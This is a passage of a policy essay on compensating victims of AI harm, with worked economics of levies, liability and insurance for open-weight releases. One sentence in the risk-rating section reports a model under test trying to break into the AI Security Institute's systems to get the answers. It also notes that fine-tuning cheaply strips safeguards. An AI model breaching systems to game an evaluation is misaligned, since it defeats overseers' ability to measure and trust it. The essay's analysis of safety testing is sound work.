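Developers would be tempted to understate the risk, so Trout would pay the experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it, and earns more for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts say that a disaster is likely, but the group predicted that only 10% would, that answer scores ln(0.30/0.10), or about 1.1. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most of the others to be honest. Trout would also consider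 leaving out a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

This is a cleverer way to set a rate than charging by revenue, but it would be excessive for claims of $35,000, and small image models would fall below the threshold. Trout also recommends spending the fees on safety research and other AI programmes, so victims would depend on the government finding the money after a disaster.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the leading AI companies cover each other's unpaid damages. Suppose one company causes a $10 billion catastrophe and can pay only $4 billion. The others would split the remaining $6 billion in proportion to their risk scores, which would be based on measures such as compute, model size and revenue. A company with 30% of the total score would owe $1.8 billion. This would give companies a reason to watch each other and share safety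 tools.

The scheme could create moral hazard, because a company might take more risks if its competitors would pay for some of the damage. Friedman's main answer is to make the company at fault use up its own money first. A more serious limitation for open weights, which Friedman acknowledges, is that the other companies owe nothing until a court holds one liable. The scheme therefore pays nothing if the only wrongdoer is an unknown user. It wouldn't help the patient either, since a small health start-up isn't a leading AI company and its debts aren't catastrophic.

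*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* considers victims in one country harmed by AI from another. In one example, which closely resembles case C, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model, and it is unclear whether the American developer would owe anything for bad advice. The paper discusses a layered system like the one in Europe's nuclear treaties, in which private insurance pays at least €700 million, the country with the reactor provides another €500 million, and the member states together add €300 million. It doesn't propose a particular institution for AI, partly because rivalry between countries makes agreement difficult.

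The paper also questions whether taxpayers should backstop an industry that keeps its profits. This is a good reason to structure a government backstop as a loan repaid by later levies. It's a weaker reason to have no backstop, because victims would lose most without one.

### AI taxes for other purposes

American politicians proposed several taxes on AI in 2026, mostly to deal with lost jobs. A House bill from Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would tax major AI companies at 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raised more. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in those companies.

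Ramzanali lists 34 possible AI taxes, on things like data centres, chips, personal data and layoffs. None is specifically for compensating people harmed by AI, but a legislature could spend the proceeds of most of them that way. Ramzanali also cites a poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, so a levy might be popular.

These taxes would raise far more than a compensation fund needs. A 3% tax on $100 billion would bring in $3 billion, and the hypothetical fund would need only 3.5% of that. Setting aside this share would save the cost of collecting a separate levy. But the House bill ties its rates to unemployment, which has little to do with how many people are harmed, and a later Congress could spend the money on something else. A separate levy would protect victims somewhat better, as long as Congress didn't let it expire.

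## Deciding who qualifies and how much is paid

Once a levy raises money, the fund needs rules for spending it. Strict rules keep the fund from paying for harm that had little to do with AI, but they also exclude some people with genuine losses.

### A claim from start to finish

There is no AI compensation fund to copy, so this process is invented, with parts borrowed from older funds. The teacher in case A would go through six steps.

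1. She reports the images to the platform and the police, then files a claim online with links and screenshots.
2. The fund looks for someone who could pay her instead. It orders the platform to hand over the account details and waits up to 60 days.
3. She proves her losses with therapy receipts, the bill from the firm that hunted down copies, and a letter from her school about her unpaid leave.
4. A caseworker checks that AI made the images, mainly by comparing them with the photographs on the school's website.
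5. The fund decides how much to pay, and she can appeal to someone who had no part in the decision.
6. She transfers her legal claim against the stranger to the fund, up to the amount she received.

The deadline for the first step should run from the day she discovers the images. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which the US government created after the 2001 terrorist attacks, has a similar rule for illnesses that appear late. Claimants must register within two years of when they knew, or should have known, that they had a qualifying illness (Szymendera, 2024, *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*).

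Reporting the images can also destroy evidence, because a platform that deletes them within 48 hours may delete the upload record too. The law should require the platform to keep a sealed copy of both.

The fund should keep its search for a defendant short. A $200 request to the platform with a 2% chance of leading to someone who can repay $20,000 would recover $400 on average, so the fund should make it. It shouldn't spend $8,000 on a forensic investigation with the same odds.

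The last step needs a rule about whether the fund or the victim gets paid first. Suppose the fund pays the teacher $20,000 of her $35,000 loss, and the police later find the stranger, who has $10,000. If the fund takes that money, she remains $15,000 short, but paying her first would reduce her shortfall to $5,000. Paying her first makes more sense, because funds of this kind recover so little that doing so would hardly affect the levy.

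### Three tests of AI involvement

The fourth step depends on how the law defines harm from AI. The law could require the claimant to show that someone used AI, that AI made the harm possible, or that an open-weight model in particular made it possible.

The strictest test would reject many of the people the fund exists to help. Suppose 1,000 people have genuine claims like the teacher's, with images made by open-weight models in 700 cases and closed models in 300. Suppose also that caseworkers can confirm that someone used AI in 950 cases. Identifying the model requires an ancestry test or something similar, and victims rarely have the files needed for that. If experts can confirm an open-weight model in only 200 cases, 500 of the 700 victims of open-weight models get nothing.

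The middle test is also hard for the teacher to meet. The stranger might have been good enough at Photoshop to make the images without AI, and she can't prove otherwise because she doesn't know who he is.

In cases like that of the architects (case B), the loosest test would pay many victims of ordinary crime. In the earlier example of 1,000 small firms that lost their files, AI agents carried out 50 of the attacks. Suppose that in another 600, a human intruder used a chatbot for something minor, such as correcting the spelling in an email that tricked an employee into revealing a password. If each firm spends $60,000 on rebuilding its files, paying the 50 costs $3 million. Paying every firm whose attacker used AI costs $39 million, of which $36 million goes to victims of ordinary crime. Both totals assume perfect evidence of how each attacker used AI, which the fund won't have.

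A different test for each kind of harm may be better. For sexual images, it could be enough that someone used AI. For hacking, AI should have to be a significant factor. That is close to the standard for illnesses after September 11, which requires that a person's exposure at the site be "substantially likely to be a significant factor" in causing or worsening the illness.

Nobody can tell whether dust from the World Trade Center caused a particular person's asthma, so the health programme that certifies these illnesses relies mostly on hours of exposure. According to Szymendera, someone who did search and rescue work at the site in the first four days needs at least 4 hours there, while someone who only passed through Lower Manhattan in those days and missed the dust cloud needs at least 20. Doctors assess people with fewer hours case by case.

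An AI fund could use similar shortcuts. It could presume that an agent was a significant factor if a firm's logs show thousands of varied actions at a speed no person could manage, and review other cases individually. This would work a bit like the vaccine injury table. Ordinary automated scripts can also act quickly, so the rule would also need to require signs that the software was adapting to what it found.

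The fund may still want to estimate how much harm comes from open-weight models, so that it can divide the levy fairly. It could do this by examining a random sample of claims. With 20,000 claims a year and examinations at $8,000 each, a sample of 200 would cost $1.6 million, compared with $160 million for every claim. If experts could classify every claim in the sample, the estimate would usually be within about seven percentage points of the truth. In practice they would fail to classify many, which would skew the estimate towards models that are easy to recognise.

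### How well can anyone detect AI?

People are poor at recognising AI-made images. *How Good Are Humans at Detecting AI-Generated Images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 12,500 people, shown a mixture of real and generated pictures, judged 62% of them correctly. Guessing would have given about 50%.

Deepfake detectors often do well in the laboratory and much worse on material from the internet. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected fakes that people had shared online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake, freely available detectors scored lower on this material than on older test sets, by 45% for images, 48% for audio and 50% for video. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

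AI-generated text can be easier to identify, at least when there is a lot of it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five such people to judge whether each of 300 articles was AI-generated. Their majority verdict was wrong only once. A threatening email gives a reader much less evidence than an article does, and fine-tuning may have hidden any watermark.

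Suppose a fund receives 1,000 claims about fraudulent phone calls, 800 of which involved a cloned voice, and relies on a detector that is right 85% of the time. The fund would wrongly reject 120 victims of voice cloning and wrongly accept 30 claims that didn't involve a cloned voice. Many victims won't have a recording to test. Image and voice generators have improved since 2025, so the real error rate could well be higher.

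A detector's result should therefore be one piece of evidence among several. The teacher barely needs a detector, because the original photographs are on her school's website and show her fully dressed.

### False claims

People could defraud the fund in several ways. Someone could use AI to make sexual images of himself, post them from a throwaway account and claim to be a victim. A firm whose own employee deleted its files could blame an AI agent. A real victim could add fake therapy invoices, written by a chatbot, to a genuine claim.

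Even a perfect detector would not stop the first kind of fraud, because AI really did make the images. It could help the fraudster by confirming his story. Genuine photographs create a different problem. If a former boyfriend publishes one and the fund covers only fakes, the victim has a strong reason to say it is fake.

The best protection against forged documents is to get records from someone other than the claimant. The original September 11th fund did this, according to *Final Report* by Feinberg, Biros and colleagues. Employers supplied lists of staff who had died, the Social Security Administration confirmed benefits, and the FBI checked names before any payment. The fund sent only 28 of more than 7,400 claims to investigators, and five people had been convicted by the time the report came out.

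An AI fund should expect more fraud than the September 11 fund had. The list of people who died on September 11 was limited, whereas anyone with a computer can produce a fake image of himself. The fund could still ask a claimant's therapist whether the sessions took place, and ask the platform whether the images came from the claimant's own internet connection. It could also pay the therapist instead of the claimant.

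Random audits would help with the rest. If a false claim pays $5,000 and auditors catch one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $45,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. Few fraudsters could pay that, so the fund would probably need to audit more claims or pay less on claims without receipts.

### Individual awards after September 11

The original September 11th fund is the best-known attempt to work out how much each victim of a disaster lost. Congress created it 11 days after the attacks, partly to protect the airlines from lawsuits. People who filed claims gave up the right to sue the airlines and most others, but they could still sue anyone who knowingly took part in the attacks.

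Staff of the 9/11 victim compensation fund estimated how much each person who died would have earned, added an amount for pain and suffering, and subtracted other payments such as life insurance. They used standard computer models, but families could also explain their circumstances in person. The fund held 3,962 hearings. Awards ranged from $250,000 to over $8 million, according to JURIST's *9/11 victim compensation report released; shows success, inequities* (2004).

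In 33 months the fund paid $7.049 billion for 2,880 deaths and 2,680 injuries. About 97% of the families of those who died took part. Running costs were $86.9 million, or 1.2% of the awards.

That percentage is a misleading guide for an AI fund. It was low because the average award was about $1.27 million, and because the lawyer in charge, Kenneth Feinberg, and his firm worked for free. The cost per claim was about $11,700, a third of what the teacher lost.

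In 2011 Congress reopened the fund for people who became ill after working or living near the crash sites. By August 31, 2026, it had received another 112,302 claims and awarded $18.56 billion, according to the office that runs it (VCF 2026). The fund's annual report for 2025 says running costs were less than 3% of total spending, or at most about $4,900 per claim. This is much cheaper than the original fund, but still far too expensive for a scheme that pays $5,000.

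The reopened fund is also slow. In August 2026 it was deciding claims from before May 2025, so even claimants who had sent all the right documents waited about 15 months. Paperwork seems to be a bigger obstacle than the medical rules, because the fund had denied 15,393 claims on procedural grounds and only 2,838 on substance. More than two decades after the attacks, many people can no longer easily prove that they were there, so the fund now gets staff lists from some employers to help them.

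It also pays nothing for mental health conditions. An AI fund should avoid copying this rule, because those conditions are the main injury in cases like the teacher's.

### Full damages, fixed sums or a cap

Court-style awards caused resentment as well as expense. A firefighter's widow would ask why she was getting less than a stockbroker's widow, and people whose husbands had bought life insurance complained that the fund deducted the payout. After assessing the claims individually, Feinberg and colleagues concluded that paying everyone the same amount might have been better. They added that victims who receive a modest flat payment should keep the right to sue.

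The four methods below would treat the three invented victims very differently. The amounts in the schedule and the limits are also invented.

| Method | Teacher | Architects | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full damages | $35,000 | $180,000 | $250,000 |
| Fixed schedule | $10,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Proven losses up to $50,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 40% of every proven loss | $14,000 | $72,000 | $100,000 |

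A fixed schedule is the cheapest to run because the fund only has to decide whether the claimant qualifies. It can also include something for distress, which claimants can't document with receipts. The United States already makes a fixed payment to some victims of child sexual abuse images for similar reasons. But a fixed payment of $50,000 would be generous to a patient who missed a week of work and far too little for one who could never work again.

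A cap pays small losses in full and leaves large ones mostly unpaid. This suits the teacher very well and the architects reasonably well, because a business can buy insurance for the rest. The reopened September 11th fund similarly limits individual awards. For pain and suffering, it pays at most $90,000 for most illnesses and $250,000 for cancer, except in special circumstances.

Paying everyone the same percentage of their losses gives most of the money to the people with the largest losses, even though it sounds fair. Congress chose this method for the fund that compensates American victims of state-sponsored terrorism. According to Edgeworth Economics' *An Empirical Analysis of Payments to Victims of the September 11th Attacks*, the original plan was to pay every claimant the same share of what they were owed each time money came in. This is a sensible way to divide unpredictable income,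 but a fund with a steady levy has less need of it.

The fund must also decide how to treat money that victims receive from other sources. The patient in case C gets $12,500 from the start-up's bankruptcy. If the fund subtracts this from his loss, he still has $237,500 of unpaid losses and gets the full $50,000. If the fund subtracts it from the $50,000, he gets only $37,500. The first rule is fairer because the two payments together still cover only a quarter of his loss.

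A mixture would probably work best. The fund could pay $5,000 for the images themselves, without proof of distress, plus proven costs up to $25,000. The teacher would get $30,000. Only people with serious physical injuries would need an individual assessment costing thousands of dollars.

### Why pay only victims of AI?

Two women each lose $10,000 to a caller who pretends to be a grandson in trouble. The first caller uses an AI-cloned voice, and the second is a good mimic. A fund for victims of AI harm would pay only the first woman, although both lost the same amount and are equally blameless.

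One reply is that the fund's money comes from companies that contributed to the first crime but not the second. A motor fund doesn't pay people who fall down the stairs, and few of them would expect it to. This is a good reason for AI companies not to pay the second woman, but somebody else still could. It is also a much weaker reason if the levy falls mainly on companies that sell closed models, or if taxpayers cover the fund's losses.

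Supporters can also point to scale, since a mimic might make 20 calls a day while a program with cloned voices could make thousands. That is a good reason to worry more about AI fraud and to spend more on preventing it. It is a less convincing argument about compensation, because the first woman's $10,000 loss is no worse for her if 5,000 other people lost money too.

The most practical reply is that legislatures rarely help everyone at once. The September 11th fund paid nothing to families of those killed in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Feinberg and colleagues considered several justifications for this, including that the September 11 attackers were foreign, and found none convincing. They instead defended the fund as a whole nation's response to an extraordinary event, and advised against creating another in advance.

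If they are right, political feasibility counts against an AI fund as much as for it. Deepfakes and deleted files hurt people one at a time, so no single event shocks a country into acting. Lawmakers might create a fund only after a spectacular AI disaster, and then limit it to that disaster's victims.

The argument about who contributed to the harm is the strongest of the three, but none of them justifies compensating the second woman, who would be paid only under a broader scheme.

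### New Zealand's general scheme

New Zealand went further than any other country in this direction. *Accounting for ACC* (St John, 2025) traces the country's scheme to a 1967 royal commission led by Sir Owen Woodhouse, which argued that society should prevent accidents, rehabilitate the injured and compensate them. The scheme began in 1974 and covers residents and visitors who have an accident, whoever was at fault. In return, they give up the right to sue for compensatory damages.

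The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which runs the scheme, receives more than two million claims a year in a country of just over five million people. Most are for minor injuries. Employers, workers and motorists pay levies, and the government also contributes. ACC's *Service Agreement 2026/27* (2026) explains that ACC keeps the money in five accounts, divided by how injuries happen, and that one account can't subsidise another. Motorists generally pay more the more they drive, partly through a charge on petrol, so levies reflect risk to some extent.

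To be compensated for a broken leg, a New Zealander only has to show that an accident caused it. A court there would have no reason to ask whether a robot, a driver or a loose paving stone was responsible. For physical injuries, this removes the need for any test of AI involvement.

The scheme would still do little for the three invented victims. It doesn't cover property or business losses, so the architects would get nothing. It covers mental injury mainly when it follows a physical injury, certain sexual crimes or a traumatic event at work, so the teacher would probably get nothing either. Even the patient might not qualify, because the scheme normally covers heart attacks and strokes only when medical treatment or work caused them, and a chatbot's advice might not count as medical treatment. The two women who lost money to a fake grandson would both get nothing.

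Broad cover is also expensive, and what it includes tends to change. ACC reports that a Court of Appeal ruling extended what the scheme owes without any extra funding, and that claims from victims of sexual abuse increasingly strain its finances. Investment News reports that in mid-2025 the scheme expected existing claims to cost NZ$63.6 billion and had NZ$51.1 billion invested to pay for them. Inside Government's *Minister announces independent review of ACC* reported that a former minister announced levies on workers and businesses would rise by up to 5% a year for three years.

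Few countries are likely to replace their injury law to deal with deepfakes. It might be easier to set up a smaller scheme that covers everyone who suffers one kind of harm, whether or not the offender used AI. Britain's bank refunds for fraud victims already work this way, and banks would refund both women if they had sent the money by an eligible bank transfer.

The same could be done for sexual images. Suppose 1,500 people a year are victims, 1,000 through AI fakes and 500 through genuine photographs published without consent. Paying each victim $5,000 would cost $7.5 million. A levy on AI companies could provide $5 million, and the government or the platforms could cover the other $2.5 million. No victim would have to prove that the images were fake, and AI companies would pay only for the share of the harm that involved AI. The fund would have to estimate that share, which it could do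 from a sample of claims.

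## How each scheme changes the decision to release weights

Eligibility rules matter a great deal to victims, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights will mostly consider how much publishing could cost it. A fund can pay every victim in full even if publishing costs the developer nothing. Such a fund would compensate more people without reducing the number harmed.

### The judgment-proof problem

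The basic economics comes from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), which studied people and companies that could cause more damage than they can pay for. A man with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses only $30,000, so he takes too little care and does the dangerous thing too often. One of Shavell's examples is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage, because it can't lose more than $100 million.

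Someone with $30,000 in assets who could be liable for $100,000 may reasonably decide not to buy insurance, because 70% of the premium for a $100,000 policy would pay to cover the $70,000 that no court could collect from him.

Shavell's model assumes that victims can find whoever hurt them. For open-weight models, the formula needs a second number, *q*, the chance that a court ends up holding the developer liable. If *L* is the loss and *A* is everything the developer owns, then:

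expected payment for a loss = *q* × (the smaller of *L* and *A*)

*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, uses much the same formula. It treats the two problems separately because a low *q* discounts every claim, while a low *A* caps claims.

Limited assets and uncertain liability can have the same effect on a developer's decision. Suppose a release carries a 6% chance of a $1 billion disaster, and safeguards costing $10 million would cut the chance to 2%. The safeguards are worth buying because they prevent $40 million of expected harm. But a developer with $200 million that is certain to face liability expects to pay $12 million without them and $4 million with them. It would spend $10 million to save $8 million, so it skips them. A developer with $500 million and a 40% chance of liability has the same expected payments, so it skips them too.

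It does matter when a precaution makes a disaster smaller instead of less likely. Suppose the precaution would reduce the damage from $1 billion to $400 million. The developer with $200 million loses everything either way, so it has no reason to pay anything for this. A developer with several billion dollars and a low *q* still has some reason. (Creditors can't seize money that a developer has already spent on safety, which makes safety a little cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. With a 2% chance of disaster, the saving on $10 million of safeguards is only about $200,000.)

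For everyday harm like the teacher's in case A, most developers could easily pay $35,000, so the problem is that *q* is close to zero. For a catastrophe, the developer's limited assets may matter more. The stranger who fine-tuned the image model on pornography probably has both a low *q* and few assets, and hardly any scheme would change his behaviour.

### One release under six rules

Suppose a developer would earn $50 million from releasing a model's weights, mainly through cloud sales and publicity. The release would cause $60 million of expected harm to other people. Safeguards costing $10 million would reduce the expected harm to $20 million.

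Releasing the model without safeguards leaves society $10 million worse off. Releasing it with safeguards leaves society $20 million better off ($50 million minus $10 million minus $20 million), so the developer should release it with safeguards. The developer's own profit is separate from society's gain, and it is zero under any rule if the developer keeps the weights to itself.

| Rule | Profit without safeguards | Profit with safeguards | What the developer does |
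|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $50 million | $40 million | Releases without safeguards |
| Liability for 10% of harm | $44 million | $38 million | Releases without safeguards |
| Fund financed by taxpayers | $50 million | $40 million | Releases without safeguards |
| Flat levy of $20 million | $30 million | $20 million | Releases without safeguards |
| Flat levy of $60 million | −$10 million | −$20 million | Doesn't release |
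| Levy equal to expected harm | −$10 million | $20 million | Releases with safeguards |

The taxpayer-financed fund is much better for victims than no liability, but the developer behaves the same in both cases. A small levy on AI revenue hardly changes the developer's behavior either. At a rate of 0.105%, a developer with $100 million in revenue from the release would pay only $105,000.

Neither flat levy rewards safeguards, because the developer pays the same amount whether or not it buys them. The larger levy prevents the $60 million of harm, but it also stops a release that could have been worth $20 million to society.

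The developer buys safeguards only if they reduce its bill by more than the $10 million they cost. A levy of $15 million, refunded in full to anyone with good safeguards, would therefore persuade it just as well as a levy that ran from $60 million down to $20 million. The total bill matters for a different decision, which is whether to release the model at all. (Real companies calculate less neatly than this, and field studies of existing funds are a better guide to how strongly they respond.)

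### Lawsuits, insurance and immunity

Lawsuits that fully compensated victims for 10% of the harm did not change the developer's choice. Safeguards cost $10 million and prevent $40 million of harm, so they save the developer money only if it has to cover more than 25% of the harm.

A fund could help reach that figure. One victim with a $35,000 loss won't hire an $8,000 expert to find out whose model was responsible, but a fund that has acquired 1,000 such claims could examine a sample and sue once. This works only if the law makes the developer liable. Courts could also multiply the damages. If developers pay in one case out of ten, ordering them to pay ten times the loss makes their average payment equal the average loss. But the developer in the teacher's case would then owe $350,000, which many judges would consider outrageous, and multiplying damages doesn't help if nobody ever identifies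 a developer.

Immunity has the opposite effect. Suppose lawsuits would make the developer pay for 30% of the harm. It would earn $32 million without safeguards and $34 million with them, so it would use them. Now suppose a legislature copies the vaccine programme by replacing the lawsuits with a flat levy of $6 million. The developer would still earn $34 million with safeguards, but it would now earn $44 million without them. It would therefore drop them, and expected harm would rise from $20 million to $60 million.

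#### Would negligence work better?

Under strict liability, a careful developer still pays for the harm that remains, but under negligence it pays nothing if it was careful enough. Because care saves the developer more under negligence, Shavell concluded that negligence works better when injurers can't pay in full.

The same is true when *q*, the share of cases in which the developer faces liability, is low. If *q* is 20%, strict liability leaves the developer with $38 million without safeguards and $36 million with them, so it skips them. Negligence leaves it with $38 million without safeguards and $40 million with them, so it buys them. Under negligence, the safeguards are worth buying once *q* exceeds about 17%, compared with 25% under strict liability.

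Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan object that a careless defendant normally pays only for harm that care would have prevented. In this example that is $40 million, because $20 million of harm would have happened anyway. The careless developer now expects to pay $8 million instead of $12 million and earns $42 million, so it skips the safeguards again. The threshold returns to 25%, and negligence loses its advantage. But courts may not be able to separate preventable harm from the rest so precisely, particularly when they can't tell which model caused it, so negligence probably keeps some of its advantage in practice.

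#### Making developers insure

A law could require developers to carry insurance before releasing weights, so that compensation isn't limited to the developer's own assets. The premium works much like a risk-rated levy if the insurer can check the safeguards and charges less for good ones, and like a flat levy if it can't check them. Shavell showed that in that case compulsory full insurance can be worse than no insurance, because the injurer no longer risks even its own assets.

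Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can keep people with little money from doing worthwhile activities. A university laboratory might be unable to afford insurance for a model that is less dangerous than a rich company's.

Insurance also does little about a low *q*, because insurers charge only for claims they expect to pay. If the developer in the example faces liability for 10% of the harm, a fair premium is $6 million without safeguards and $2 million with them, and that $4 million difference is too small to change its decision. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on that group's plans for AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) say that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose unless the companies also face liability.

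Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, combines several of these tools. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes his plan as strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. The punitive damages would apply to near misses. If there are ten near misses for each $1 billion disaster, and the developer could pay only $200 million after a disaster, courts could recover the missing $800 million by charging the developer an extra $80 million, which it can afford, for each near miss.

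Trout doubts that this would work well. Courts would have to guess how close each incident came to a disaster, and their guesses would vary so much that a company might spend its money on lawyers rather than safety. When weights are open, someone must also identify the model that caused the near miss, so the plan raises the amount a developer could owe but does little to raise the chance that it pays.

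### When charging for the full harm blocks a good release

The levy equal to expected harm led to the right decision because the developer kept all the benefits of release. A developer rarely keeps them all when it gives its weights away. A clinic can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and the developer earns nothing. Researchers also benefit, including those who built the ancestry tests that a fund might one day use.

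Suppose the release earns the developer only $25 million but is worth another $30 million to other people. The harm and the safeguards are the same as before. With safeguards, society gains $25 million from the release, which is $55 million of benefits minus $10 million for the safeguards and $20 million of harm. But if the developer has to pay for all the harm as well as the safeguards, it loses $5 million by releasing the model, so it keeps the weights private.

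Open-weight advocates' most persuasive economic argument against full liability is that a company selling access to a closed model can raise its prices to cover the harm, whereas a developer that releases its model for free can't.

A government could make the release worthwhile for the developer by paying it a grant of slightly more than $5 million or by charging less than the full harm. A levy of half the expected harm would leave the developer with $5 million if it used safeguards and a loss of $5 million if it didn't. The half-rate levy also favours safeguards in the original example, where the developer would earn $30 million with them and $20 million without. The fund would collect only $10 million towards $20 million of harm, so taxpayers or a general levy on AI revenue would have to cover the rest. This seems a reasonable price for keeping a release worth $25 million.

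A negligence rule could also make release profitable. A developer certain to face liability for carelessness would earn $15 million with safeguards and lose $35 million without them. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence partly because it better accounts for benefits to other people. But victims would get nothing for the $20 million of harm that still occurs with safeguards, unless a fund paid them.

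#### The case for liability

Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that disagreement about the risks of AI makes liability more useful. Lawmakers who can't agree whether a model is dangerous will struggle to write safety rules for it. A liability rule doesn't require that agreement, because the developer pays a lot if the pessimists are right and very little if they are wrong.

Weil also thinks the negligence test is too narrow. If a man in an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was drunk or texting, but not whether his trip was worth the risk or whether he should have driven a smaller car. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly, asking whether the developer used well-established safety methods but not whether it should have built such a model at all. Strict liability makes the developer consider both questions.

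Weil is especially concerned about bystanders, such as the teacher. Customers who dislike a dangerous product can buy another one, but she never chose the model that someone used against her.

Weil responds to the objection that liability would discourage innovation by arguing that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will have plenty of reason to invest in it even after paying for the harm. This is convincing when the company collects most of the value, but much less convincing in the $25 million example, as Weil largely accepts. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says that strict liability for misuse "runs into trouble" when releasing weights brings large benefits that the developer can't capture. He would use strict liability only if the risks to outsiders were greater than the benefits to outsiders.

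In the example, the choice between strict liability and negligence depends on which version of the model the court considers. Without safeguards, outsiders face $60 million of harm and receive $30 million of benefits, which suggests strict liability. With safeguards, the harm falls to $20 million, which suggests negligence. Weil's reservation is about benefits that developers can't preserve while cheaply reducing the risk. Since cheap safeguards exist here, it makes more sense to count only the $20 million of harm that would remain with them.

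He is stricter about AI systems that misbehave on their own. A Rhode Island bill he helped design, SB 358, would make the developer liable if a model did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. The teacher couldn't use such a law, because the stranger meant to hurt her. The architects in case B might be able to, if the agent destroyed their files without being told to. But they would have to find out whose model it was, and the developer would argue that whoever removed its safeguards should have foreseen the damage.

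Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, takes a harder line and opposes a liability exception for open-source AI. Courts once protected charities from lawsuits because they did good works, but later abandoned that protection. Choi argues that an exception for open-source AI would repeat the mistake, because generosity doesn't excuse anyone from taking care. A charity that offers free bus rides still has to check the brakes. This is a good argument against immunity for careless developers, but it doesn't show that careful ones should pay for all the remaining harm.

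### What could set a risk-rated levy?

The developer in the example knew the expected harm to the nearest million. Nobody knows the expected harm from a real model that precisely, so a fund would have to estimate it from something it can measure.

Before a model's release, a tester could ask it to help with harmful tasks and record how often it complies. This is fairly quick, but developers can train a model to do well on the test without making it much safer elsewhere. The model may also interfere with the result. Porcaro mentions a July 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute that a model under test tried to break into the institute's systems to find the answers.

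A better test for open weights would give testers a realistic budget to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, then measure how dangerous the model is. The levy would be based on that result, so a developer whose safeguards can be removed within an hour would pay nearly the same as one who released a model without any.

Staged access would provide more evidence. The developer could first offer the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, and release the weights some months later. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends a similar process, in which a regulator first decides whether a system needs a trial, then uses the results to decide whether to allow its public release.

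They prefer setting the levy before release to taxing harm after it happens, because people disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what a developer really expects. Suppose the levy is due only after harm happens, and an optimistic developer expects $12 million of harm without safeguards and $4 million with them. After paying the levy, it expects to earn $38 million without safeguards and $36 million with them, so it skips them, even though the true harm without them is $60 million. Setting the levy before release avoids this problem, but the regulator then needs a good estimate of the harm itself.

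A trial can be worth paying for even if it often ends with the developer withholding the weights. Suppose the $10 million safeguards are equally likely to work, leaving $20 million of harm, or fail completely, leaving $60 million. Releasing the weights immediately would make society either $20 million better off or $20 million worse off, for an average of zero. If a $2 million trial shows whether the safeguards work, the developer can withhold the weights when they fail and lose only the $12 million spent on the safeguards and the trial. The average then rises to a gain of $3 million. The trial would have to let outside testers fine-tune the model, because watching ordinary customers wouldn't show what strangers will do with the weights.

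Past claims, the usual basis for car insurance premiums, would work less well here. A new developer has no record, and fine-tuning may hide which base model was involved. A charge that arrives years after a release also affects the decision to release only if the developer expected it at the time. Past claims would be more useful for correcting the tests, because repeated claims involving models with good scores would show that the scores aren't measuring the right thing.

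Trout's survey-based fee for training runs could also apply here, but it would affect the decision to release weights only if the survey included separate questions about open-weight models.

Ramakrishnan warns that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, since what they find could be used against them. A levy could have the same effect if a bad test result raised the developer's charge. The fund could avoid this by starting every developer at $60 million and reducing the charge only for those that let independent testers examine the model, so developers that avoided testing would pay the most. Small, low-risk models would need an exemption or a cheap standard test, because few hobbyists could afford a full examination.

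### Do safeguards survive fine-tuning?

The evidence so far is mostly discouraging for safeguards that developers add at the end of training, such as teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that fine-tuning can remove these safeguards cheaply. Fine-tuning can also hide watermarks.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because the model then has to learn it from scratch. In 2025, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed texts related to biological weapons from a dataset and trained language models on the rest. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. They were fairly small, though, and could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

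Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking. It concluded that the fine-tuned versions were still less capable than its closed model o3. This is a sensible kind of test, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of how much levy it owes.

For image models, filtering out sexual content won't stop a determined stranger like the one in case A, who can train the model on pornography. It might still stop people who want to make sexual images but don't know how to fine-tune a model.

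In the original example, the release was worth making because safeguards cut the harm from $60 million to $20 million. If they cut it only to $50 million, society loses $10 million from the release. But if the fund trusts the developer and sets the levy at $20 million, the developer still earns $20 million and goes ahead, and the fund is $30 million short. To justify the release, the safeguards must still prevent at least a third of the harm after people have tried to remove them.

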